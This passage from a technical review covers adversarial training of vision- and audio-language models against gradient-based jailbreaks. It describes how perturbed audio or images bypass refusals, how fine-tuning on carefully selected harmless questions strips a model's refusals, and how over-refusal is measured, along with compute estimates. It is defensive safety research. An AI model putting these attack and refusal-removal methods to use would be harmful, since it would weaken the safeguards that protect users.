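- **Where the perturbation enters.** SafeMLLM normally perturbs learned vectors after the adapter, while Malik and colleagues perturb pixels. But *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* reports nearly the same protection for LLaVA when training perturbed a real image instead. Both papers use LLaVA-1.5 7B, so the point of entry probably isn't the main reason for the conflict.
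- **The size of the perturbation.** A smaller limit can't explain SafeMLLM's success, because ImgJP could change the image without limit, while Malik and colleagues stopped at 8/255.
- **How closely the attack fits each case.** ImgJP reuses one image across many requests, while Malik and colleagues optimise a separate perturbation for every test image. This could account for some of the gap.

The attack damages the encoder's output, but the information is still in the image, because adding random noise to the attacked image let LLaVA with ordinary CLIP recover much of its performance. Malik and colleagues found that this worked even when the attacker allowed for the noise, though they don't claim that it would stop a fully adaptive white-box attack. Some information may also survive in the encoder's output in a form that the backbone failed to learn to use, perhaps because the inner attack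 was too strong from the start.

A direct test would train LLaVA behind ordinary CLIP, using the same pixel attack, on written harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless images paired with captions. If the explanation is right, the model should learn to refuse under attack but still fail to describe attacked images. SafeMLLM's evaluation measured ordinary performance only on clean images, so it doesn't test this.

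### Does the order carry over to audio?

When the harmful request is in the perturbed recording itself, the backbone can't ignore the audio and refuse. A spoken jailbreak is closer to captioning in this respect, because both require the backbone to use the audio.

But to jailbreak the model, an attacker usually has to leave enough of the request intact for the backbone to understand it, and a backbone that understands the request could learn to refuse it. If a perturbation makes a request for malware look exactly like a request for a cake recipe, the model will answer with a recipe, which is no use to the attacker. An attacker can also force the model to output a harmful sentence prepared in advance, but this gives them no new information.

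On this reasoning, a model probably needs a robust encoder to answer accurately under attack, but not for every improvement in refusals. This fits the experiment by Alexos and colleagues, in which adversarial training made their larger model safer under attack even though its audio encoder probably stayed frozen.

Their result has another possible explanation. Only the harmful recordings had perturbations, so the model could have learned to refuse whenever it detected one, whatever the request was. This shortcut might stop some attacks, but it could also make the model refuse harmless speech with unusual noise. Adding perturbed harmless requests to the training and test sets would help separate the two explanations. But the model would then have to recover the right answer from damaged features, which is the difficulty Malik and colleagues ran into.

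One way to handle that difficulty is to train for a refusal when the audio no longer supports an answer. In *AnchorPrompt*, Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026) keep an audio-language model frozen and train a block of prompt vectors placed between the audio and the question. The training target is the model's answer to the clean version if the perturbed recording still contains the evidence, and a refusal if it doesn't. They report fewer invented answers under severe corruption and few false refusals on clean audio. These refusals are for missing evidence, not harmful content, but choosing targets in the same way could be useful in adversarial training.

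Even if a robust encoder isn't strictly necessary, starting with one is a sensible plan for audio. It would at least partly fix the weakness that Ziv and colleagues exploited, and the backbone would only have to tolerate smaller shifts in the encoder's output. The main obstacle is that no suitable encoder seems to exist.

Wang and colleagues used about 5.12 billion training samples in the first of ΔCLIP's three pretraining stages. The closest speech work, which trained all layers of Wav2Vec2 and similar encoders, used only 100 hours of speech. That scale is much closer to FARE's brief fine-tuning than to adversarial pretraining.

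Researchers already pretrain audio encoders on captions without adversarial perturbations. *Revisiting Audio-language Pretraining for Learning General-purpose Audio Representation* (2025) compares training an encoder to match audio with captions and training it to support caption writing, then connects the frozen encoders to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Adding an inner attack to the matching objective would give an audio counterpart to ΔCLIP.

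Captions of general sounds may not be the best training data for stopping spoken jailbreaks, though. Zhou and colleagues connected five ordinary encoders to the same backbone. An encoder trained to recognise sound categories had the best average on MMAU, a broad audio benchmark, but Whisper-large-v2 did especially well on speech. Like captions, transcripts pair audio with language, so adversarial training on speech recognition may be a better starting point for this purpose.

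In the same comparison, encoders that the Qwen Team had trained together with its own language models scored 7 to 13 points below the best encoder on MMAU. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such encoders transfer only partly to a different language model when just the adapter is retrained. A robust encoder trained as part of one model could have the same problem, so developers would need an audio version of Malik and colleagues' alignment test before starting a long training run.

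Developers who start from a robust encoder should also test quiet speech. When Malik and colleagues went from the mildest reduction in image contrast to the most severe, captioning scores fell by 95% with the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-L and 31% with ordinary CLIP. An encoder that learns to ignore small changes may also lose faint detail, such as a soft voice in a recording.

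## What each placement does to the backbone's refusals

Adversarial training can make a model harder to attack but less safe overall if it weakens the model's existing refusals. Few researchers have measured refusals after adversarial training, so most of the evidence here comes from ordinary fine-tuning and safety fine-tuning of audio-language models.

### Three behaviours to measure separately

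A model should refuse harmful written requests, refuse harmful spoken requests, and answer harmless requests in either form. A good score on one of these is weak evidence of a good score on the others.

Refusals of plainly harmful requests often carry over from text to speech. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found little loss across eight model variants when no jailbreak was used. Gemini-3-Pro refused more often in speech (92.1%) than in English text (82.5%). But when asked to repeat, format or save a secret such as an account number, it leaked the secret 23.9% of the time in text and 77.7% in clean speech. A developer who tests only requests for weapons or malware could miss a gap like this.

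Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, and a typical written example is a model that declines to explain how to kill a Python process. In speech, background sounds can also show that a request is harmless. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tests this with recordings of sentences that seem harmful alone but harmless with the sounds around them, such as those of an emergency response. Over-refusal ranged from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini-2.5. It fell in every model when the researchers added a written description of the background, so the models had apparently made too little use of the sounds themselves.

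When a model's refusals of spoken requests are weak, the cause may be the backbone or the path into it. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two for question answering by comparing the original text model on text, the speech model on text, and the speech model on speech. The same method works for refusals. If the refusal rates were 98%, 95% and 80%, the backbone would have lost 3 points in training and the switch to speech would account for another 15. On ordinary tasks, *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) reports average drops of 8.79% from fine-tuning and 16.46% from poor alignment between speech and text.

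### What a frozen backbone preserves

For a typed request $t$, the probability of an answer $y$ is $P_\theta(y\mid t)$, which doesn't depend on the encoder's weights $\phi$ or the adapter's weights $\psi$. If training changes only those weights, the model refuses the same written requests as before, including any harmless ones, given the same system prompt and sampling settings.

This guarantee covers only requests without audio. If a typed request comes with a recording, the backbone also processes the audio embeddings, which can affect whether it refuses. The guarantee also requires the word embeddings to stay frozen, because every written request passes through them.

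Spoken requests have no such guarantee. A new encoder can preserve every word and still deliver embeddings that trigger the backbone's refusals less strongly.

As an invented example, suppose a harmful request has a refusal margin of 3, and the margin falls by 2 for each unit that the embeddings move in a certain direction. If retraining the encoder moves the clean embeddings 2 units in that direction, the margin drops to −1 and the frozen backbone complies. Moving them 2 units in the opposite direction raises the margin to 7, but could also make the backbone refuse harmless requests. The clean-feature anchor of a drop-in encoder limits how far the features move, but not in which direction.

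A frozen backbone can refuse speech fairly well. Foo and Lee found that DeSTA2.5, whose backbone is frozen, refused 87% of harmful spoken requests, compared with 100% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 68% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 60% for Voxtral. DeSTA2.5 also passes a transcript to its backbone, which probably helps. Without its refusal rate on the same requests in writing, it's unclear how much of the 13% it didn't refuse is due to the audio path.

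A robust encoder that learned to ignore faint sounds might also increase over-refusal by removing the background audio that makes a sentence harmless. This could happen even if the encoder didn't make any request sound more harmful. AOR-Bench would be a good test for this.

### How harmless training data can remove refusals

The backbone's weights produce refusals of text, refusals of speech and ordinary answers, so training that updates those weights on any one of these can change the other two. Text and speech refusals overlap only partly, though. In Foo and Lee's tests, a refusal direction computed from speech had 73% of the full effect on text.

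Roh and colleagues showed in April 2026 how easily the backbone can lose its refusals. They fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on harmless spoken questions and answers, keeping the audio encoders frozen and updating only LoRA matrices in the backbone. They then played the models 520 harmful requests from AdvBench in synthetic speech, without any attack.

They also varied how they chose the harmless questions. One method ranked questions by how close their transcripts were in meaning to harmful requests. Others compared the recordings, using the model's own encoder or a separate speech encoder. The table shows each model's worst result on one dataset of factual questions, next to its result for the same number of random questions.

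| Model | Harmful answers before | After random questions | After the most damaging selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 87.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 24.6% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 12.3% | 37.7% |

The selected questions look harmless. One is about when the polio vaccine was developed, and the nearest harmful request to it in the encoder's feature space is about hacking a corporate network. A person reviewing the training data would have no reason to remove the polio question.

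The most damaging kind of data differed between models. For Kimi-Audio, it was the quarter of the questions closest in meaning to harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-Omni, it was the questions closest to harmful requests in its own encoder's features, and questions selected by sound generally did more damage than those selected by meaning. Training on questions selected by sound made Audio Flamingo 3 safer, with harmful answers at 2.9% to 3.7%. Roh and colleagues attribute these differences to how each model converts audio for its backbone. They may be right, but they also trained Kimi-Audio at ten times Audio Flamingo 3's learning rate and for more epochs, which could explain part of the difference in severity. The worst cases were also picked from many combinations, so they probably overstate the damage a typical developer would see.

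The results also depended on whether the training questions were recordings or text. Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful answers to 20.2% of spoken requests after training on recordings, compared with 2.1% after training on the same questions as text. Qwen2.5-Omni showed the opposite pattern, with 9.4% after recordings and 16.3% after text, so a developer can't assume that text is the safer choice for every model.

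Roh and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuse them. In Audio Flamingo 3, activity along a refusal direction near the end of the backbone fell from about 186 to between 8 and 34. The corresponding measurement for Qwen2.5-Omni is weak, because computing the direction requires examples of compliance and the original model complied with only one request. Better evidence that the models still recognise harmful requests comes from a system prompt that told them to refuse such requests. It cut harmful answers from 65.6% to zero in one version of Kimi-Audio, from 24.4% to zero in Audio Flamingo 3 and from 30.1% to 0.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni.

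The prompt may also make the model refuse harmless requests, which these figures don't measure because they cover only answers to harmful ones. In AOR-Bench, safety prompts generally increased over-refusal, in some cases to 100%.

Roh and colleagues also tried training on the harmless questions furthest from harmful ones. This made Audio Flamingo 3 safer than it was before fine-tuning, and selecting the questions by meaning did the same for Kimi-Audio on AdvBench. Qwen2.5-Omni still became less safe, giving harmful answers 1.7% to 10.8% of the time. Training on data that included written reasoning barely reduced the safety of the two models tested, apparently because they sometimes noticed the harmful intent while reasoning.

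The harmless requests used in adversarial training therefore need as much attention as the attack. Developers add them to keep the model from refusing everything, but training on them can also weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Mixing in harmful requests, both clean and perturbed, should counteract this, though nobody appears to have measured the right balance of harmless and harmful requests for speech.

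### Safety training can also go wrong

In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) measured all three behaviours after safety training on three generations of Qwen audio models. They froze the encoders and trained LoRA matrices in the backbones. Their results show that even training meant to improve safety can weaken refusals.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,400 spoken questions with safe answers raised the share of Qwen2-Audio's answers that were harmful from 10.9% to 36.1% on written requests and from 6.2% to 19.8% on spoken ones. Another method trained the models to return to a refusal after a few words of compliance. It nearly eliminated harmful answers from Qwen-Audio, the oldest of the three models, but made it refuse 85.5% of harmless questions.

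The researchers' own method, reshaping representation space (RRS), trains on the last internal vector before the model writes its answer. It starts with the average difference between this vector for harmful questions that the model refuses and for harmless ones that it answers. To get refusals from models that would otherwise comply, the researchers add a written instruction to refuse. They then keep only the coordinates that do most to raise the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal from these models ("I'm sorry"). Call the result $s$. If $v_0(x)$ is the original model's vector for question $x$, the training target is

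$$v^*(x)=\begin{cases}v_0(x)+s & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful,}\\ v_0(x)-s & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless.}\end{cases}$$

Training minimises

$$\sum_x\|v_\theta(x)-v^*(x)\|_2^2+\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original weights. The first term pushes harmful questions toward refusal and harmless ones away from it. The second keeps the weights close to where they started. Without it, Qwen2-Audio refused 9.1% of harmless questions instead of 2.1%.

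The training set has 700 harmful questions, each with a harmless twin in similar words. For example, "How do I teach my dog to kill cats?" is paired with a question about teaching the dog to befriend them. The twins make it harder for the model to learn to refuse questions just because they contain certain words. In a simpler method that trained only the first word of the answer, using twins instead of unrelated harmless questions lowered the average over-refusal rate by 6.19 points.

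| Model, before and after RRS | Harmful answers, spoken question with written instruction | Harmful answers, written only | Harmful answers, spoken only | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.7% → 7.5% | 19.5% → 0.5% | Not supported | 1.1% → 2.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.1% → 5.9% | 10.9% → 2.8% | 6.2% → 2.4% | 1.3% → 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.0% → 2.1% | 13.1% → 2.7% | 8.6% → 1.7% | 1.7% → 2.2% |

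Refusals improved for both text and speech, while over-refusal rose by only 0.88 points on average. This is good evidence that updating the backbone can strengthen refusals without much over-refusal. However, the harmless questions in the test were fairly easy, since the original Qwen2-Audio refused 1.3% of them, compared with 17.8% of the recordings in AOR-Bench. Over-refusal might rise more on harder cases.

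RRS also isn't a defence against gradient-based jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues didn't train on perturbed recordings, and they warn that adversarial attacks on the audio may still work. A developer could combine RRS's harmless twins with adversarial training, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### Keeping what the backbone already knows

Developers face a similar problem when they first teach a text model to process audio. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA trained the model Audex to take in and produce both text and audio with little loss of text ability.

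They first trained only the adapter and the new embeddings for audio output. They kept the backbone frozen, along with the text embeddings, because training the text embeddings had made the model's text worse. After this warm-up, they unfroze the backbone and mixed large amounts of text into every stage. The audio encoder stayed frozen throughout. A final stage of reinforcement learning used only text but had little effect on most audio results.

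Freezing therefore protected the backbone while the new parts were still poorly trained. Once the backbone was trainable, text ability depended on the training data and the order of the stages. Audex scored 86.4 on the knowledge test MMLU-Redux, and its text-only backbone scored 86.3. On instruction following, Audex scored 77.8 and the backbone scored 82.9.

Good average results can hide the loss of one ability. When Kong and colleagues instead combined all the tasks into a single stage after the warm-up, most scores barely changed, but the model's success at finding a fact in a very long text was 6.0%, compared with 99.3% after training in stages. Refusals could also be lost without much change in other scores. The main text results for Audex cover reasoning, knowledge, instruction following, long documents and tool use, but not refusals of harmful requests, so they don't show whether the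 method preserves those refusals.

Adversarial training can include a more direct safeguard. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen and colleagues have the original text model answer each harmless request, then penalise the trained model for departing from that answer. For a harmless request $x$, the penalty is

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t},v)\big),$$

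where $y_{<t}$ is the original answer up to word $t$ and $v$ is a perturbation of the trained model's hidden layers.

The model is trained to give a normal answer even when its hidden layers are perturbed, which discourages it from refusing whenever it detects a perturbation. SafeMLLM's utility loss also protects ordinary answers, but it uses unperturbed examples. For speech, a developer could apply the same penalty while perturbing harmless recordings.

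### Refusals after adversarial training on speech

Alexos and colleagues tested whether their models still refused harmful speech when there was no attack. The table shows the share of safe answers. It also includes text-only versions of the same language models, which the team had fine-tuned on written safety data.

| Training | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, no separate safety stage | 48.4% | 59.1% |
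| Speech, safety fine-tuning | 85.3% | 97.0% |
| Speech, adversarial training | 90.7% | 100% |
| Text only | 91.2% | 97.8% |

Adversarial training did not weaken refusals of ordinary harmful speech and may have strengthened them slightly. For the large model, its results differ from those of safety fine-tuning by only two answers, if the test used the same 66 requests as the attacks. Even a perfect score on 66 requests is compatible with a true failure rate of about 4.5%. The small model's percentages don't match any whole number of answers out of 66, so its test set may have been different.

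The results don't show whether the speech models still refused written requests, because the text-only figures come from separate models. They also can't show how well adversarial training preserves refusals inherited from the backbone, since FLAN-T5 had little safety training to lose.

Alexos and colleagues also didn't test harmless requests that sound risky, such as how to store household poisons safely, so the 100% could come from a model that refuses far too much.

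### Checks after each placement

A developer should keep a copy of the original model and give it and the adversarially trained model the same requests, in both writing and speech. The requests should cover several kinds of harm, because refusal rates can differ a lot between them. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports higher refusal rates for drug abuse, financial crime and privacy violations than for some other categories.

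| Placement | Harmful written requests | Harmful spoken requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | Confirm that answers are unchanged | Full test | Full test in speech, including quiet background sounds |
| Adapter only | Confirm that answers are unchanged | Full test for every backbone that gets a new adapter | Full test in speech |
| Backbone only | Full test | Full test | Full test in text and speech |
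| Whole model | Full test | Full test, then repeat with the original encoder and adapter | Full test in text and speech |

When only the encoder or the adapter is trained, any change in the answers to text prompts points to a mistake, such as word embeddings left trainable. When the whole model is trained and refusals are lost, putting the original encoder and adapter back can help find the cause. If the model starts refusing spoken requests again, the retrained encoder or adapter is probably responsible. If it doesn't, the backbone may have changed, or it may no longer work well with the original parts.

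The spoken tests should include a request for a transcript, to catch a model that seems safe only because it misheard. Evaluators also need to judge whole answers, not just the opening words.

The harmless set should include requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. Some of the spoken harmless requests should also have the same kind of perturbation as the harmful ones, to show whether the model detects the attack instead of the harm.

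AOR-Bench combines the two kinds of error in one score. If $T$ is the share of harmful requests refused and $O$ the share of harmless ones refused, the score is

$$\frac{2T(1-O)}{T+(1-O)}.$$

A model that refuses everything scores zero, and one with $T=0.9$ and $O=0.2$ scores about 0.85. Developers should still report $T$ and $O$ separately, because a model with $T=0.8$ and $O=0.1$ gets the same score but answers twice as many harmful requests.

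Anyone who later fine-tunes the model should repeat these tests, even if the new data is harmless and the encoder stays frozen.

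## What each placement costs on long audio

Most of the compute in adversarial training goes to the inner attack, so the total depends on how much of the model each attack step has to run. Training the encoder alone takes several times less compute than the alternatives if the attack only tries to change the encoder's features, but almost as much as training the whole model if the attack targets the model's answer.

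### What one training example costs

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, counts three equally large matrix multiplications per layer in ordinary training. The forward pass uses one to compute the layer's output. The backward pass uses two, one to compute the gradient for the layer's input, which earlier layers need, and one to compute the gradient for the weights, which the optimiser needs. Each matrix multiplication takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per weight for every position in the sequence, so the three take about six.

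An attack step changes the recording and not the weights, so it skips the weight gradients and takes four operations. Let $P_E$ and $P_B$ be the number of weights in the encoder and backbone, and $n_E$ and $n_B$ the number of positions each processes. The adapter is small enough to ignore. With $K$ attack steps followed by a weight update that costs $U$, one training example costs

$$C_{\text{features}}=4K\,P_En_E+U,\qquad C_{\text{answer}}=4K\,(P_En_E+P_Bn_B)+U.$$

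Freezing the backbone saves its weight gradients, which are part of $U$, and the optimiser's memory, but it doesn't remove the $P_Bn_B$ term. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues, 2025) puts the optimiser's memory at 12 bytes per trained weight for AdamW, a standard optimiser, or about 92 GB for a backbone of 7.7 billion weights. If the attack's loss depends on the answer, the gradient still has to pass back through every layer of the backbone to reach the recording.

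Qwen2-Audio's pretraining had the same structure. According to *Zero-Shot Cognitive Impairment Detection from Speech Using AudioLLM* (2025), it froze the language model and updated only the encoder, using gradients passed back through the frozen language model.

LoRA also saves less computation than its small number of trained weights suggests. Thinking Machines calculates that it takes slightly more than two thirds of the operations of full training. Zheng and colleagues count six operations per backbone weight for QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights, which implies no saving. Their timings fit the lower count better. QLoRA took about two hours on a task that took one hour with a method that only runs the backbone forward, at two operations per weight, which suggests about four operations per weight for QLoRA.

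### Thirty seconds of audio

For thirty seconds of audio, take an encoder of 0.64 billion weights with 1,500 positions and a backbone of 7 billion weights with 800. The 800 positions are Qwen2-Audio's 750 audio embeddings plus about 50 for the prompt and answer. One attack step then costs

$$4\times0.64\times10^9\times1{,}500\approx3.8\ \text{trillion operations}$$

in the encoder and

$$4\times7\times10^9\times800\approx22.4\ \text{trillion}$$

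in the backbone. The full path costs about 26 trillion, or 6.8 times as much as the encoder alone.

These sizes are close to the published ones. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives 1.55 billion weights for the largest Whisper model, including a decoder that most audio-language models leave out. *Qwen-Audio* (2023) lists 640 million for the encoder and 7.7 billion for the backbone, Qwen-7B. Chu and colleagues report 8.2 billion for all of Qwen2-Audio, slightly less than those two combined. Using 7.7 billion for the backbone would raise the figure for the full path to about 28 trillion.

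The table shows the total, including the weight update, for 3, 30 and 50 attack steps. Alexos and colleagues used 30 and 50 steps, and three steps were enough in the vision experiments that started from a robust encoder.

| Weights trained | What the attack does | 3 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Perturbs the waveform to move features | 19 | 123 | 200 |
| Encoder | Perturbs the waveform to change the answer | 107 | 815 | 1,340 |
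| Adapter, or LoRA in the backbone | Perturbs the waveform to change the answer | 103 | 812 | 1,336 |
| LoRA in the backbone | Perturbs the embeddings to change the answer | 92 | 696 | 1,144 |
| Whole model | Perturbs the waveform to change the answer | 118 | 827 | 1,351 |

*Trillions of operations per thirty-second training example. The first row includes one pass through the original encoder, which supplies the target features.*

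With 50 attack steps, the choice of which weights to train changes the compute needed by about 1%, as long as the attack perturbs the waveform and targets the answer. Targeting the features instead cuts compute by 85%. Training an adapter to keep its own output stable would also take little compute, because that attack doesn't run through the backbone.

The estimate leaves out the spectrogram, differences in hardware efficiency and the comparisons between positions in the attention layers. Those comparisons add about 29% to the encoder's compute per attack step but only about 2% to the backbone's, because the encoder is narrower and processes more positions. Including them lowers the ratio from 6.8 to about 5.6.

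For full training of any network, adding a $K$-step attack through the same network multiplies the compute by $1+2K/3$, which is 3 times the ordinary amount for three steps and 34 times for fifty. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an eight-step attack on a text model's hidden layers takes about two thirds of the training compute. The formula would give 84%, but the paper's update also trains on a clean copy of each input, which makes the attack's share smaller.

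### The measured gap on Qwen2-Audio

Ziv and colleagues timed both kinds of attack on Qwen2-Audio, using the same graphics card and a batch size of one. They trained no weights in either run, so the times cover only the inner attack.

| 1,000 attack steps | Through the encoder | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 min 2 s | 7 min 28 s |
| Steps per second | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Peak memory | 7.81 GB | 15.51 GB |

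The encoder-only attack ran 3.7 times faster, a smaller gap than estimated for thirty-second audio. Shorter recordings probably explain much of the difference. They came from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks whose clips average about 12 seconds. According to *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026), Qwen2-Audio pads its input so that the encoder always processes 1,500 positions. If the software drops the padding before the backbone, a 12-second clip gives the backbone only about 360 positions, including text. The estimated ratio is then 3.6, or about 3.1 with attention included.

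The gap would be smaller still for the short requests common in jailbreak tests. A two-second recording takes up about 50 audio positions in the backbone but, with padding, requires as much encoder computation as a thirty-second one. The full path would then take only about 1.7 times as many operations as the encoder alone. Removing the padding would restore most of the encoder's advantage.

The memory comparison is harder to generalise. Qwen2-Audio's 8.2 billion weights alone need about 16 GB at two bytes each, which is roughly the reported peak for the end-to-end attack. That run presumably compressed the weights or saved memory in some other way, so a standard set-up would need more.

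Alexos and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on eight graphics cards with 24 GB each. If half of those epochs were adversarial, with 50 attack steps in each on every one of the 6,600 harmful recordings, the total would be 16.5 million steps. At the speeds measured on Qwen2-Audio, that would take about 2,080 GPU-hours end to end and 560 through the encoder. Larger batches and shorter recordings would lower both figures.

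Generating attacks also took longer than training in a vision example. In *Beyond Language Priors* (2026), 100 PGD steps took about 15 seconds per image, or roughly 12 GPU-hours for 3,000 images, while ordinary fine-tuning of LLaVA-7B on 6,000 samples took 31 minutes. The paper's method computes its perturbations only once, whereas adversarial training recomputes them throughout training.

### From thirty seconds to ten minutes

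Whisper's encoder accepts thirty seconds of audio at a time, so a developer has to split a longer recording. *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with sliding windows in a system that animates speakers from audio. A ten-minute recording makes twenty windows if they don't overlap, so the encoder needs twenty times as much computation as it does for one window.

The backbone receives all the windows together, and each position attends to every earlier one. With $L$ layers of width $d$, one attack step costs it about

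$$4P_Bn_B+6Ld\,n_B^2.$$

The second term is the attention compute, which grows with the square of the input length. Qwen-7B has 32 layers of width 4,096. Ten minutes of audio and a short prompt fill 15,050 positions at Qwen2-Audio's rate, assuming the backbone accepts an input that long.

| Cost of one attack step, including attention | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, in thirty-second windows | 4.9 trillion | 99 trillion | 20 times |
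| Backbone | 22.9 trillion | 600 trillion | 26 times |

Attention rises from 2% of the backbone's compute to 30%, and would reach half at about 24 minutes of audio. The encoder attends within windows, which keeps its attention to 22 trillion operations per step. Attending across the whole ten minutes would take 442 trillion.

An adapter that shortens the sequence more would narrow the gap between the full path and the encoder alone. At Qwen3.5-Omni's 6.25 vectors per second, ten minutes of audio would fill only about 3,800 positions, and the same 7-billion-weight backbone would need 118 trillion operations per step. The full path would then take about twice as much compute as the encoder alone, instead of seven times as much.

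Memory is likely to run out before time does. To compute gradients, the backward pass needs many of the intermediate values, or activations, from the forward pass. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) gives the storage for one layer as

$$sbh\left(34+\frac{5as}{h}\right)\ \text{bytes},$$

where $s$ is the number of positions, $b$ the batch size, $h$ the layer's width and $a$ its number of attention heads. The part with $s^2$ comes from storing a score for every pair of positions. Software can recompute those scores when it needs them, or it can keep only each layer's input and recompute the rest. The table applies the formula to the example backbone, with 32 heads and a batch of one.

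| What the backbone stores | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 6.8 GB | 1,227 GB |
| All except the attention scores | 3.6 GB | 67 GB |
| Only the input to each layer | 0.2 GB | 3.9 GB |

Zheng and colleagues note that gated linear units, a common type of layer, raise these memory needs by about half. *LST* (2022) explains that freezing the original weights and training only small added parts can cut activation storage by at most about half, because the chain rule still needs values from the frozen layers.

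An encoder-only attack on features largely avoids this problem. If the windows don't overlap, each window's features depend only on that window, so the software can attack one window, discard its activations and move to the next. Peak memory is then the same for ten minutes of audio as for thirty seconds. An attack on the answer can also process the encoder one window at a time, but the backbone still has to handle the whole recording at once.

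### Ways to cut the cost

Recomputing activations is the safest way to save memory because it leaves the attack's gradient unchanged. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) notes that full recomputation doubles the time of the forward pass. An attack step then takes six operations per weight instead of four, which is about 50% more compute. Recomputing only the activations that take little compute to produce adds much less. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that this halved the memory of each backbone layer without slowing training.

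Using fewer attack steps saves the most compute. Going from 50 steps to 3 cuts the compute for whole-model training by 91%, but the model may learn to resist only weak attacks. In the experiment by Alexos and colleagues, successful attacks needed an average of 8 steps even against the model with no separate safety stage, so a three-step attack with the same step size would rarely succeed. Larger steps might compensate, but nobody seems to have tested how few steps are enough for speech.

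A developer can also limit adversarial training to the stage where it helps most. Malik and colleagues found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that when the encoder was already robust, adding adversarial training to the alignment stage lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 42.0 and raised question accuracy from 30.2% to 30.7%. They judged the gain too small to justify the compute.

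Cropping a ten-minute recording to one thirty-second window cuts the compute for each attack step by a factor of about 25. This loses little in a feature-level attack on an encoder that processes each window separately. When the attack targets the model's answer, however, cropping misses attacks that build up across the recording or exploit weaker refusals after a long input. The defence in *Rebellion* held up well against three seconds of added sound but much less well against twelve, which is a reason for caution about cropping.

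Perturbing the embeddings instead of the waveform reduces computation by only about 15% in the thirty-second example, because the encoder accounts for little of the total. The reduction is much larger if the attack also shortens the sequence. SafeMLLM replaced an image with a few learned vectors. If 16 learned vectors replaced the 750 audio embeddings, an attack step would take about 1.8 trillion operations instead of 22.4 trillion, but so few vectors may be a poor substitute for perturbed speech.

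*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) reports that an embedding-level attack added only about 25% to training time for two vision-language models. The models were trained with reinforcement learning, which already involved generating 16 answers to each prompt, so the attack added a smaller percentage than it would in ordinary fine-tuning.

Another approach is to run the attack on a smaller copy of the model. He et al. removed a quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward layers, computed perturbations on this copy and used them to train the full model. This cut the operations per training step by about 20%. When they combined it with a method that trains only 0.0118% as many weights as full fine-tuning, the reduction averaged 29.6%, with a moderate loss of robustness. They tested text classifiers, not models that generate answers.

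*Stride-k Subsampling* suggests a similar approach for audio. The method drops positions inside the encoder without retraining, and one setting reduces Qwen2-Audio's 750 audio embeddings to 187. A developer could run the inner attack on the subsampled model, but the perturbations might work less well on the full model. Deploying the subsampled model as well would avoid that problem.

Some savings from ordinary fine-tuning don't carry over to adversarial training. The ladder method that Zheng and colleagues study trains a small side network, so weight updates need no backward pass through the backbone, but an attack on the answer still needs gradients through it. They also suggest saving the frozen backbone's activations to disk and reusing them, which doesn't work here because every attack step changes the activations.

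### Spreading the cost over several models

A shared encoder saves more compute as more models use it. With 30 attack steps on thirty-second recordings, feature-level training of one encoder takes 123 trillion operations per example, compared with 827 trillion for training a whole model. For five models, the shared encoder still takes 123 trillion, while training each whole model separately takes 4,135 trillion. The shared encoder could therefore be trained on about 34 times as many examples with the same compute.

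This advantage depends on brief fine-tuning being enough, because adversarially training an encoder from scratch would take much more compute. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 256 segments at a time for about a million updates, or 268 million thirty-second segments. Repeating that for the encoder with a three-step attack would take about $4.6\times10^{21}$ operations. Training one whole model with a 50-step attack on 330,000 thirty-second examples, as many as in the Alexos recipe, would take about $4.5\times10^{20}$. The shared encoder would need to replace about ten such runs to match their total compute.

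The break-even point is higher for newer encoders. Qiu and colleagues report that the Qwen Team trained Qwen3-Omni's encoder on 20 million hours of audio. One adversarial pass over that much audio, with three attack steps, would take about as much compute as 90 of the whole-model runs. A company already planning to train an encoder at that scale would instead compare adversarial training with its planned run, and a three-step attack would roughly triple the compute for that run.

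A drop-in encoder may fit fewer models than were built from the original encoder, since many developers, including Qwen2-Audio's, kept training their copies. A developer who retrains the other parts of the model has more freedom. Malik and colleagues used one robust image encoder in both LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, and it beat ordinary CLIP and FARE in both. Each model still had to be trained to work with the encoder, but a new model would need much of that training anyway.

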